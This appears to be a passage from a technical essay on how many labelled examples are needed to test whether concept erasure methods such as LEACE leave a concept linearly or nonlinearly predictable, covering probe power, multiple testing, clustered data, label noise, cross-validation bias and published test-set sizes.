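A probe with unlimited training data would have an accuracy of Φ(Δ/2). Limited data reduce the effective separation from Δ to Δ²/√(Δ² + 4d/n), because the probe learns the direction of μ + ξ and only the part of μ along this direction helps it. The geometry is the same for the eraser, which removes that part of μ and leaves the rest.

An ideal accuracy of 52% corresponds to Δ = 0.100. With d = 768 and 7,200 training examples, 4d/n is 0.427, more than forty times Δ², so the learned direction is almost entirely noise. This reduces the effective separation to 0.015 and the expected accuracy to 50.3%. The table shows how accuracy rises with more training data, and how many test examples are needed at each training size to detect the advantage with 80% power.

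| Training examples | Expected accuracy | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 50.30% | 168,000 |
| 25,000 | 50.55% | 51,000 |
| 100,000 | 50.99% | 15,700 |
| 300,000 | 51.41% | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 51.75% | 5,100 |
| Unlimited | 52.00% | 3,900 |

Capturing half of the advantage takes about 100,000 training examples. In general, capturing half of an ideal advantage of ε takes about 0.053 × d/ε² examples.

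A researcher who trains on 7,200 examples and tests on 15,500 has enough test data to detect a one-point advantage, but would notice this two-point leftover only about 19% of the time. The confidence bound from the test set would be correct for the trained probe, whose true accuracy is close to 50%, but someone with more labelled data could train a more accurate probe. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about privacy attacks, that a better-equipped attacker may succeed where one with little data fails.

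A probe can detect leftover information much more easily in fewer dimensions. If the same leftover lay in a known ten-dimensional subspace, a probe trained on 7,200 examples would reach 51.6% accuracy. A researcher can reduce the number of dimensions before training, for instance by keeping only the directions in which the representations vary most, but the probe will then miss any leftover in the discarded directions.

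The formula is for a simple linear probe, and other linear probes can do better or worse. Regularisation helps if the leftover lies mostly in high-variance directions. Estimating the covariance makes the probe worse, especially when the training examples do not greatly outnumber the dimensions. There is no comparable formula for a neural network. A practical check is to train the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training data. If its score is still rising between half and all of the data, the probe has not yet learned everything it could.

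### Celebrity photographs and chest radiographs

The CelebA experiment tests both formulas together. He and colleagues used 161,840 photographs in five folds. In each fold, they fitted the eraser on about 93,000 photographs and trained the probes on about 23,000. All the representations had 768 dimensions. The linear probes' average AUCs on new photographs, which are the figures to explain, ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 across the four image models.

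If the eraser has n_e fitting examples and the probe has n_p training examples with the same prevalence, the two formulas combine neatly. The probe captures a share of

1/√(1 + n_e/n_p)

of the separation that the eraser left behind, whatever the number of dimensions. The eraser had four times as many photographs as the probe, so the share is 1/√5, or 45%. The predicted AUCs depend on how common the attribute is:

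| Prevalence of the attribute | AUC of an ideal linear probe | AUC after training on 23,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.551 | 0.523 |
| 20% | 0.564 | 0.529 |
| 10% | 0.585 | 0.538 |
| 5% | 0.616 | 0.552 |

The middle column uses the paper's formula, which He and colleagues treat only as a rough upper reference because a real attacker has to learn the direction. The measured averages are towards the upper end of the last column, although many of the attributes were more common than 10%. The calculated leftover is therefore roughly the right size but probably too low.

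One likely reason is that CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, so its 93,000 photographs carry less information about the class means than 93,000 independent examples would. Another is that the scores are not exactly normal, so two groups with equal mean scores can still have an AUC different from 0.5. Part of the measured advantage could therefore remain even with unlimited fitting data. The calculation also leaves out regularisation, which affects what a logistic-regression probe learns.

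The leftover linear predictability was small compared with what the neural networks could detect, and fitting LEACE on more data would not have reduced the latter.

The approximation is much less accurate for the chest radiographs. TC-LEACE, the eraser that treats each diagnosis separately, had only about 100 images with a chest tube but no pneumothorax to fit on in each fold. For this group, the formula predicts an error of about 2.8 standard deviations in the estimated difference, which would give an ideal linear probe an AUC of 0.98 and a trained one about 0.81. The logistic-regression probe reached only 0.651. The strong-signal assumption probably fails here, because an error that large may well exceed the true difference.

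A further analysis showed that the shortage of fitting data was nevertheless the main reason the AUC was as high as 0.651. When He and colleagues also fitted TC-LEACE on the images to be released, still leaving out the probe's training images, the AUC in this group was only 0.502. With the two secondary image models, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.666 to 0.539 and from 0.635 to 0.497.

If the records to protect are already known and labelled, including them in the fitting sample is therefore effective against linear probes. It does not protect records that arrive later, and it makes the erasure harder to check. Suppose a researcher fits LEACE on n = 7,200 examples and only then splits the erased data into two halves, each with equal classes. The class means are equal over the whole sample, so any difference between them in one half is exactly reversed in the other. A linear probe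 that learns the difference from the first half will be wrong more often than right on the second. With d = 768 dimensions, its accuracy would be about Φ(−√(d/n)), or 37%. This score comes entirely from the overlap between the samples and does not measure predictability on new data, though it could be mistaken for a strong reversed signal.

### Detecting a difference without learning it

Learning a useful part of the direction in which the class means differ requires on the order of d/Δ² examples, but order √d/Δ² is enough to detect that the means differ at all.

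The reason is that a test needs only one number, the squared distance between the two sample means. Multiply this distance by n/4, where n is again the total number of examples in two equal classes. If the true means are equal and the coordinates are whitened, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 768 dimensions, the mean is 768 and the standard deviation about 39. The noise makes a large contribution, but its size is predictable, and a researcher can subtract it. A true distance of Δ adds nΔ²/4 on average. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, this addition must be about 2.487 standard deviations, which gives

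n = 4 × 2.487 × √(2d)/Δ² ≈ 14√d/Δ².

Detecting a leftover with an ideal accuracy of 52% takes about 39,000 examples, or 43,000 after allowing for the extra variance that a real difference adds. Learning half of the advantage took about 100,000, not counting examples for testing. The gap widens with the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, detection takes about 140,000 examples and learning half of the advantage takes 1.3 million.

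In terms of accuracy, detection requires about 0.56 × √d/ε² samples. A probe given the right direction would need 1.55/ε². With 768 dimensions, detection without the direction therefore takes about ten times as many samples.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions with a common covariance, no test can improve on this √d dependence in the worst case, and they give the best possible power, including its constants. Hotelling's test attains this power if the covariance is known. It also does so when the covariance is estimated from the same data, as long as the number of examples n is much larger than the number of dimensions d. The test loses power when d is a fixed fraction of n and is undefined when d exceeds n. The usual substitutes ignore the correlations between coordinates or leave out the covariance entirely.

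They mainly asked whether a trained classifier can compete with Hotelling's test. A test based on the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant needs 1.77 times as much data. Although the classifier has to learn a direction first, this factor does not grow with the number of dimensions, because both tests depend on √d in the same way. Detecting the leftover with an ideal accuracy of 52% then takes about 73,000 examples in total. A probe trained on half of them has an expected accuracy of only 50.65%, about a third of the possible gain over chance, but the other half is a large enough test set to detect it.

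According to Kim and colleagues, the classifier in this regime predicts no better than random guessing in the limit but is still close to optimal for testing. Their simulations, with 200 examples per class in 200 dimensions, agreed closely with the predicted power. The result also held for heavier-tailed distributions, where the accuracy test did somewhat better relative to its competitors.

A probe barely above chance can thus be strong evidence of a leftover. The tolerance for the probe must also be stricter than the tolerance for the representation. In this example, to rule out an ideal linear accuracy of 52% or more, the researcher must show that the trained probe's accuracy is below 50.65%.

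### Estimating the best linear score directly

The squared distance between the means can also bound how well the best linear probe could do, without training a probe. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show that order √d examples are enough to estimate the share of the label's variance that the best linear function explains, even though finding that function takes order d. No method can estimate this share with fewer than order √d examples.

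Their estimator takes the dot product of the two representations in every pair of examples, flips its sign if the labels differ, and averages over all pairs. Noise in different examples is independent, so it cancels on average. If the class means truly differ, examples of the same class tend to point the same way, so that difference remains in the average. With whitened coordinates and two equally common classes, four times this average estimates Δ².

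If the representation contains no linear information, the estimate of Δ² has a standard error of 4√(2d)/n. With d = 768 and n = 7,200 new examples, this is 0.022. If the estimate is zero, the 95% upper bound on Δ² is 0.036, and the ideal linear accuracy is at most about 53.8%. A researcher who instead trained a probe on 3,600 of these examples and scored 50% on the other 3,600 could bound that probe's accuracy below 51.4%, but the resulting bound on the ideal probe's accuracy would be about 55.1%. The direct estimate gives a tighter bound on ideal accuracy from the same examples, and it doesn't depend on how well a probe was trained.

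Converting Δ² to accuracy assumes that each class is normally distributed. Estimating explained variance requires only a bound on how heavy the data's tails are, and works for any relationship between the label and the representation. Explained variance is itself a useful check on erasure, since it is zero exactly when the representation is linearly guarded.

Kong and Valiant have a similar result for the accuracy of the best linear classifier, under much stronger assumptions: normally distributed data, equally common classes and labels generated by a logistic model. The error in the estimated accuracy is then at most of order (√d/n)^½. The exponent ½ appears because accuracy near chance depends on Δ, while the data provide an estimate of Δ². Such assumptions are hard to avoid because, according to a result they cite, without any restriction on the data it is NP-hard even to decide whether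 the best linear classifier is right 99% of the time or no more than 51%, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Whitening is the main practical obstacle, because the method requires a known covariance or a good estimate of it. Unlabelled data, which are often plentiful, can provide that estimate. If the covariance is unknown but no direction has a much smaller variance than the others, a more elaborate version still works with fewer than d labelled examples, although the saving shrinks as the required precision increases. Kong and Valiant prove that the saving disappears when neither the covariance nor the strength of the signal is restricted, because the entire signal could lie in directions in which the data hardly vary. Their method was still accurate on several real datasets that did not meet the assumptions. They suggest partly whitening the data with a large generic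 collection, such as Wikipedia for text.

### Dividing the data between training and testing

When the leftover is weak, the probe's advantage grows with the square root of the number of training examples, and its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. Power therefore depends on the product of the two numbers, which for a fixed total is largest when they are equal. Kim and colleagues prove that an even split maximises the power of their test when the classes are equally common.

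The loss from a moderately uneven split is small. Training on 80% of the data and testing on 20%, a common choice in machine learning, takes 25% more data in total than an even split for the same power. A 90/10 split takes 67% more.

As the data become more plentiful, the balance shifts towards testing, because the probe gets close to its ideal accuracy and gains little from further training. If a researcher has N examples in total and a = NΔ²/(4d), the formula for the probe's accuracy implies that the best share for training is

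(√(1 + a) − 1)/a.

For the leftover with an ideal accuracy of 52% in 768 dimensions, this is 47% of 73,000 examples but only 33% of a million.

*Minimax optimal testing via classification* (Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy, 2023) also trains a classifier on half of the data and tests it on the other half. It studies broad families of distributions in which the difference need not be a shift of the means, and shows that this method needs the smallest possible number of examples up to a constant factor, or in some cases a logarithmic one. But the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for the test. Let s be the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A classifier that answers "present" about half the time needs a number of test examples of order 1/s², while one that answers "present" very rarely can need as few as order 1/s, because its answers vary less. Gerber and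 colleagues therefore recommend training the classifier to maximize the power of the test. In the earlier example of an eraser that fails on 2% of biographies, a probe that flags only the exposed biographies has this advantage.

An example can also train the probe in one round and test it in another, as long as it wasn't used to fit the eraser. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024), which compares two groups after allowing for other variables, starts with an even split and then adds a cross-fitted accuracy statistic that reuses the data in this way. The probe's scores from the two rounds are not independent, so the p-value should again come from shuffled labels.

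Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of shuffling. Shuffling only the test labels shows whether the trained probe beats chance. Shuffling all the labels and retraining the probe each time shows whether the training procedure can learn anything from the data. Both keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The second takes much more computation but can give more statistical power.

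The eraser and the probe have to split the same labelled data, and the eraser's share depends on how much data a future attacker might have. An attacker with unlimited data could use all the concept information the eraser leaves behind, so keeping the linear advantage below one point in 768 dimensions takes 1.2 million examples to fit the eraser. If the attacker has only 10,000 labelled examples, the combined formula gives about 106,000 fitting examples.

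The 258,370 training biographies in *Bias in Bios* could supply 129,000 examples each for the eraser and the probe. If the unedited representations have 768 dimensions and encode gender strongly, the gender information left after erasure would allow an ideal linear classifier to reach about 53.1% accuracy, and the trained probe should reach about 52.2%. On the 99,335 test biographies, the probe's 2.2-point lead over 50% is about 14 standard errors, so the test would detect gender even though LEACE had worked as designed. A score very close to 50% would be more surprising, and a reason to check whether the samples overlapped or the probe failed to train.

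## What makes the required number larger in practice?

The sample sizes so far are for one probe, chosen in advance and scored once on independent, correctly labelled examples. Few erasure checks meet all these conditions, and each departure multiplies the required number. Ruling out a one-point advantage takes 15,500 examples in the ideal case, but about 200,000 photographs if the researcher makes the claim for 40 layers of a model, has 20 photographs of each person with a correlation of 0.1 between the probe's answers on them, and uses labels that are wrong 10% of the time.

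### Several probes, layers or concepts

Suppose a researcher tests one probe on each of 40 layers, each at the 5% level. If the erasure is perfect and the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The Bonferroni correction tests each of K probes at level α/K, which keeps that chance at or below α. For K = 40, z_α rises from 1.645 to 3.023, and the test needs 3.74/ε² examples, 2.4 times as many as for one probe.

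Claiming that all 40 probes are below the tolerance requires no correction of α. If one probe truly has an advantage of ε or more, the claim is false, but the researcher makes it only when every upper bound falls below the tolerance, and that probe's bound does so at most 5% of the time. The claim does need more examples to keep the same power, because a perfect erasure now has 40 chances to fail. With 15,500 examples, each bound falls below the tolerance 80% of the time, and 40 independent bounds would all do so about once in 7,500 attempts. To keep the overall risk of failure at 20%, each probe may fail only β/K, or 0.5%, of the time. This raises z_β from 0.842 to 2.576 and the number of examples to 4.46/ε², which is 2.9 times as many.

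| Number of probes | Factor for detecting a leftover in any of them | Factor for showing that all are below the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

A researcher who reports which layers pass, rather than claiming that all do, makes a separate claim for each layer, so each test again needs level α/K.

These factors are upper limits because the scores of probes tested on the same examples tend to rise and fall together, so 40 layers give fewer than 40 independent chances of error. To set the detection threshold, the researcher can shuffle the test labels, rescore all the trained probes, record the highest score and repeat. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these highest scores.

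Holm's procedure also improves on Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. He et al. applied it to 12 tests on the celebrity photographs. Four of these tested whether TC-LEACE damaged a linear task probe less than LEACE did. Their p-values ranged from 0.014 to 0.039 before the correction and from 0.056 to 0.109 after it, so none remained significant.

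Significance alone is a poor filter when there are very many probes. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes on 40 sets of sentences and tested each on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations per model and sentence position. They ran each combination 100 times with different training sentences and compared the accuracies with those of probes trained on shuffled labels, using a Holm correction. They also required the average accuracy to be at least 5% above that of the shuffled-label probes. At a position where the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences did not yet differ in grammaticality, the difference ranged from −2.62% to +1.65%, and they chose 5% as a cautious limit. This margin matters because the 100 runs reuse the same sentences. More runs can make a chance pattern in 2,000 sentences highly significant, but the standard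 error from the choice of sentences stays at about 1.1 points.

### Choosing after seeing the scores

Neural-network probes depend on their random starting weights, so researchers often train several and keep the best. If they choose by test score, the chosen probe's score is too high. On 15,500 examples the standard error is 0.40 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 0.62 points, above the true accuracy. After a perfect erasure, the highest of the ten would exceed the 5% threshold 40% of the time. Restarts of the same network usually agree on many examples, which reduces the bias. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves to 0.31 points.

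This bias makes an erasure look worse than it is, so a researcher who wants to show that little is left can safely report the highest upper bound. Choosing the eraser by test score makes the erasure look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings, each of which leaves a true advantage of one point, and keeps the one whose probe scores lowest. The chosen setting will score about 50.4% on average, but it would score about 51% on fresh examples. Each setting has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the one-point test, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

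Testing each setting at 0.5% instead of 5% fixes this, but takes 29,200 test examples instead of 15,500. Choosing the setting on validation data and using the test set once usually takes fewer examples. Choices made during exploration, such as which concept to study, also need data separate from the test set. For the celebrity photographs, He and colleagues explored with 2,035 people and left the other 8,142 untouched until the main experiment. Their radiograph tests are less protected because exploratory runs had already used those images.

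### Several records from one source

Twenty photographs of one person usually tell a researcher less about a probe than photographs of twenty people. Suppose each source (a person, patient or document) contributes m examples, and the correlation between two of its answers being right is ρ. If v is the variance of one answer, the number of right answers from one source has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

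Independent answers would give mv. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, multiplies the variance of the overall accuracy and therefore the required number of examples. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

The CelebA collection has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, or 19.9 per person:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Photographs needed for a one-point advantage | Effective size of all of CelebA |
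|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 18,400 | 170,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 30,200 | 104,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 44,800 | 70,000 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 162,000 | 19,400 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 309,000 | 10,177 |

The correlation ρ depends on how much the probe's accuracy varies between sources. If the accuracy is near chance and has a standard deviation of s between sources, ρ is about 4s². A standard deviation of five percentage points, as assumed earlier for the majority vote, gives a ρ of 0.01, and 16 points would give about 0.1.

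A useless probe can still have a high ρ. For example, it may have learned to answer "man" for a face shape that is unrelated to gender in new people. It will then be right about either all or none of a person's photographs, so ρ is close to 1. If the concept is smiling and everyone smiles in half of their photographs, a probe whose answer depends only on the person is right half the time for everyone, and ρ is about zero. Repeated records therefore increase the required number most when the concept is fixed for each source, as gender usually is.

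*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that a single source is never worth more than 1/ρ independent examples, which limits the benefit of adding examples from the same sources. This limit can be severe for language models, where each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own representation. A million tokens from 1,000 documents, with ρ = 0.1, are worth fewer than 10,000 independent tokens. Differences in document size reduce this number further. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that m should then be the average size multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average.

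Noonan also shows that a dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In one experiment, about 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent rows for estimating a cutoff at the median score, but 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. The correlation between scores can also be misleading. In a set of 11,873 reading questions, scores within the same paragraph were practically uncorrelated, but whether they fell above or below the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064. When estimating accuracy, the researcher should therefore calculate ρ from the right and wrong answers, not from the representations or the probe's scores.

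For balanced accuracy, the calculation should treat each class separately. A probe that answers "woman" 60% of the time at random is correct for 60% of women and 40% of men. Pooling the classes makes this difference look like a correlation of 0.04 between answers about the same person, although the answers are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) separates the classes for the same reason.

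Evaluations of language models illustrate how large design effects can be. Miller compared standard errors that account for questions sharing a source with naive ones that don't. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Answers within a rule have a correlation of around 0.9, so the whole benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. These correlations arise partly because some passages and rules are harder than others, so they may not occur for a probe that performs near chance.

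Even a small correlation within groups can substantially raise the required number if the groups are large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one comparison of two language models needed 432 questions if all were independent. Allowing for correlation within 14 subjects of about 859 questions each raised this to 13,621, although the implied correlation was only about 0.04. The result also depended on how the questions were grouped. Of nine such comparisons, the benchmark was too small for six when the groups were subjects, five when they were finer subdivisions, and all nine when they were based on difficulty. In an erasure check, the natural group is whatever unit the researcher sampled independently, normally the person or the document.

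### Splitting and resampling by source

Keeping all of a person's records in the same data split, as He and colleagues do, prevents a probe from predicting gender by matching a face to one in its training data.

The standard error also has to treat the source as the unit. For each source, the researcher subtracts the overall accuracy from each answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong), adds up the differences, and squares the total. Adding these squares across sources, taking the square root, and then dividing by the number of examples gives the clustered standard error. The bootstrap equivalent draws whole sources with replacement, keeping each source's records together. He and colleagues resample people or patients in this way.

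If only the overall score is available, the number of sources can serve as a cautious sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 670 outputs from 52 prompts but no longer had the individual judgments, so it calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations. For a rate near 50%, this widens the 95% margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 13.

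With few sources, even the clustered formula can give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped evaluations with up to 100 questions. Of the intervals they compared, only a Bayesian one that modelled the groups contained the true accuracy as often as it should at every size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied data with several texts per person and found that accurate formula-based intervals need both the effective sample size and a t distribution with suitable degrees of freedom. With ten people and nine degrees of freedom, the one-sided 5% multiplier is 1.833 instead of 1.645. Anglin also found that a hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than resampling whole people when each person had a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had only a few. *What AI Red-Team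 Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise treats a binomial formula with the effective sample size as an approximation, and recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary between groups.

### Wrong labels

Suppose each test label is wrong with probability η, whatever the class and the representation. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.5 + ε then agrees with the recorded label with probability

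(0.5 + ε)(1 − η) + (0.5 − ε)η = 0.5 + (1 − 2η)ε.

Label errors at rate η reduce the advantage on recorded labels to 1 − 2η times its value on correct labels, so the required number of examples rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². That factor is 1.23 for 5% errors, 1.56 for 10% and 2.78 for 20%. With equal classes, the advantage in AUC is also multiplied by 1 − 2η. The tolerance must shrink in the same proportion. If 10% of labels are wrong, showing that the advantage on correct labels is below one point requires a bound below 0.8 points on recorded labels.

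Labelling part of the data twice gives an estimate of how much labelling errors increase the required number of examples. If two annotators make independent errors at rate η and agree on a share A of the examples, then 2A − 1 equals (1 − 2η)². Agreement of 82% therefore corresponds to an error rate of 10% and requires 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many examples.

Label errors increase the required sample size more when the concept is rare. At a prevalence of 5% and an error rate of 5%, half of the examples labelled positive are really negative. The required sample size then grows by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.23 for equal classes.

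Wrong labels also weaken the eraser and the probe. When the leftover is weak, 7,200 examples with 10% of their labels wrong train a linear probe about as well as 4,600 correctly labeled ones. An eraser fitted with the same error rate needs 1.56 times as many examples as one fitted on correct labels to leave the same linear leftover.

All of this assumes that labelling errors are random. If they follow a pattern in the text, such as a keyword that causes the labelling program to mislabel passages, a probe can learn to predict them. Its score can then exceed chance even though the representation contains nothing about the true concept, and more test data will only make the estimate of that misleading score more precise.

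### Cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation makes good use of a small dataset, but the pooled answers are not independent, because each example also helps train the probes for the other K − 1 folds.

Under cross-validation, pooled accuracy varies more than the binomial formula predicts because the scores from different folds are correlated. Suppose there are two folds, the erasure is perfect, the classes are equally common, and the probe classifies by the difference between the class means. In each half of the data, this difference is due to chance. Both probes score above 50% on the opposite half if the two differences point in similar directions, and below 50% if they point in opposite directions. In many dimensions, the correlation between the two scores is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the variance of the pooled accuracy is 1.64 times the binomial value. The same factor holds for more folds.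 A researcher who ignores this and tests at the 5% level will have a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Cross-validation is still worthwhile here because it scores twice as many examples as a single even split.

In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive an exact formula for the variance that separates each example's effect as test data from its effect as training data. DeLong's method for the AUC accounts only for the effect as test data. They show that K-fold designs have the smallest variance to a first approximation, whatever the number of folds, while repeated random splits add noise because they test some examples more often than others. They also cite a 2004 result that no formula can estimate the variance of K-fold cross-validation without bias for every kind of data. For an erasure check, it is simpler to compute a p-value by shuffling the labels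 and repeating the whole cross-validation for each shuffle. The shuffling must also keep records from one source together.

For the AUC, ordinary cross-validation compares each positive only with negatives in the same fold, so five folds use about a fifth of the possible pairs. O'Connell and Speiser recommend a paired design that compares every positive with every negative. Whatever the design, the result describes the average performance of the probes that the training procedure produces on samples of that size, not the performance of one finished probe. Intervals that resample only the test scores, such as those of He and colleagues, leave out the variation from retraining.

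### Scores below chance

Probes sometimes score too far below 50% for chance to explain. This is usually because the researcher split a finite dataset without replacement, so whatever is overrepresented in the training set is underrepresented in the test set.

Small differences in class balance between training sets can bias cross-validated scores downward. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the extreme case in which each fold contains one example. Holding out a positive slightly lowers the share of positives in the training set, and holding out a negative slightly raises it. Models with little to learn predict close to the training average, so they score held-out positives lower than held-out negatives. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. In an erasure check, this bias could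 make a concept that is still predictable appear to be at chance. Giving every fold exactly the same class balance removes the bias, as does dropping one training example of the opposite class for each held-out example. Dropping examples this way raised the median AUC on 49 public datasets from 0.74 to 0.81.

Balanced folds do not help if the researcher fitted LEACE on all the data, which reverses the difference between the class means from training to test, as in the earlier example with two halves. With n examples in d dimensions and K equal folds, the accuracy of a simple linear probe is about

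Φ(−√((K − 1)d/n)).

For 7,200 examples and 768 dimensions, this is again 37% with two folds, but 26% with five and 16% with ten. Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser separately for each fold, using only examples that won't train or test the probe.

Balanced groups have the same effect even without an eraser. Suppose each author contributes ten texts, five with the concept and five without, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. In 44% of cases, both test texts have the same label, and most of that author's training texts have the opposite one. A probe that identifies the author and predicts the more common training label gets both wrong. In the other 56%, the training labels are tied and the probe is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 28%. Putting all of an author's texts in the same set prevents this.

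Some data produce below-chance scores because of the concept itself. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) constructed 256 patterns, half of them true, and tested several algorithms with 4 to 256 cross-validation folds. A neural network was more than 90% accurate with few folds but fell well below 50% with more, although training accuracy always stayed above 50%. Reversing a below-chance probe's answers is therefore justified only if the reversed probe also succeeds on new, independently drawn sources.

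## How large are the test sets in published papers, and what can they exclude?

The test sets behind recent erasure results range from 300 photographs to about 100,000 biographies. If a probe scores exactly at chance, the 95% upper bound on its advantage is almost five percentage points for the photographs and about a quarter of a point for the biographies. Many published improvements are much larger than either bound, such as a fall from 35 points above chance to zero. The small test sets cannot support finer claims, such as full erasure to chance or a one-point lead over a strong competitor.

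### From linear to nonlinear erasers

Concept erasure became prominent through attempts to remove gender from word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that each represent one word. These test sets are hard to enlarge because each word supplies only one vector. Ruling out a one-point advantage requires 15,500 gender-labeled test words, in addition to the words used to fit the eraser and train the probe.

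*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes the linear methods that followed. INLP (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. R-LACE (2022) trains an eraser against a linear classifier that is trained to recover the concept. LEACE (2023) replaced these training procedures with a formula.

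All three methods target linear predictability, and nonlinear probes can still recover much of the concept information. Avitan and colleagues reran INLP and LEACE in 39 settings (13 language models with three concepts each). On average, a small neural network's accuracy still exceeded the majority-class share by about 14 points after INLP and 19 points after LEACE. About 80 test examples are enough to detect a 14-point advantage.

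Three newer erasers target nonlinear predictability as well:

- **MANCE** trains a small neural network to predict the concept, then moves each representation in a direction that changes the network's prediction. To preserve other information, it only uses directions in which similar unedited representations vary. It repeats this for 60 rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and removes two directions in which the variances of the classes differ most.
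- **Obliviator** repeatedly trains a network to rewrite the representations so that they depend less on the concept. It measures dependence with HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only for independent variables if the kernel is suitable.
- **The autoencoder** of Simai and colleagues compresses each representation into a code with a low HSIC. A second network must reconstruct the original from the code and the concept label, so the code has to keep everything except the concept.

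### Scores, sizes and bounds

The first five rows of the table compare methods for erasing gender from the language model Llama-3.2-3B's representations of the same set of biographies. These rows and the row on photographs come from Avitan and colleagues. IGBP (2023) is another nonlinear eraser, which moves representations towards the boundary between a probe's two answers. The last four rows come from Simai and colleagues. Scores, bounds and detectable advantages are in percentage points above the majority share.

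| Eraser and probe | Concept | Majority share | Test examples | Score after erasure | 95% upper bound | Minimum detectable advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, neural network | Gender | 53.9% | 2,400 | +35.0 | 36.1 | 2.5 |
| INLP, neural network | Gender | 53.9% | 2,400 | +31.7 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
| Obliviator, neural network | Gender | 53.9% | 2,400 | +15.8 | 17.3 | 2.5 |
| IGBP, neural network | Gender | 53.9% | 2,400 | +2.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
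| MANCE++, neural network | Gender | 53.9% | 2,400 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| MANCE++, neural network | 40 facial attributes | Varies | 300 | 0.0 for 36 of 40 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Autoencoder, support vector machine | Gender | 53.7% | 99,335 (assumed) | +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Autoencoder, nearest neighbours | Gender | 53.7% | 99,335 (assumed) | +3.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Autoencoder, three probes | Race, DIAL-Mention | 50.1% | Not stated | +2.8 to +7.2 | – | – |
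| Autoencoder, three probes | Race, DIAL-Sentiment | 63.1% | Not stated | −0.7 to +1.0 | – | – |

None of these scores comes with a confidence interval, so the bounds are calculated from the scores and test-set sizes. For the photographs, the last two columns assume a balanced attribute. Simai and colleagues give the share of each class but not the number of test examples, so the gender rows use the size of the standard *Bias in Bios* test split. The two DIAL datasets consist of tweets with race labels inferred from dialect. Their scores have no bound because the test-set sizes are missing.

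The bounds also assume that each score comes from a single probe that was chosen in advance and uses the representation. Either part of that assumption could be false for MANCE.

### "At chance" within half a point

For each text setting, Avitan and colleagues drew 12,000 examples and split them into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. The concepts were gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A result counts as "at chance" if the probe's accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the majority class's share, which is 12 answers out of 2,400.

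The standard error on 2,400 examples is 1.02 points, about twice the half-point margin. With exactly equal classes, a probe that guesses at random meets the criterion only 39% of the time. A probe with a true accuracy of 51% meets it 25% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 52% meets it about 7% of the time. Meeting the criterion is some evidence against a two-point advantage, but very weak evidence against a one-point advantage. Showing that an advantage is below half a point takes about 62,000 test examples.

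Unequal classes make the criterion harder to interpret. For gender, the majority share is 53.9%. A probe that ignores its input and predicts each class at random in proportion to its frequency averages 50.3% accuracy, 3.6 points lower. Its accuracy would be within half a point of the majority share only about 0.1% of the time. A probe that always predicts the more common class meets the criterion every time.

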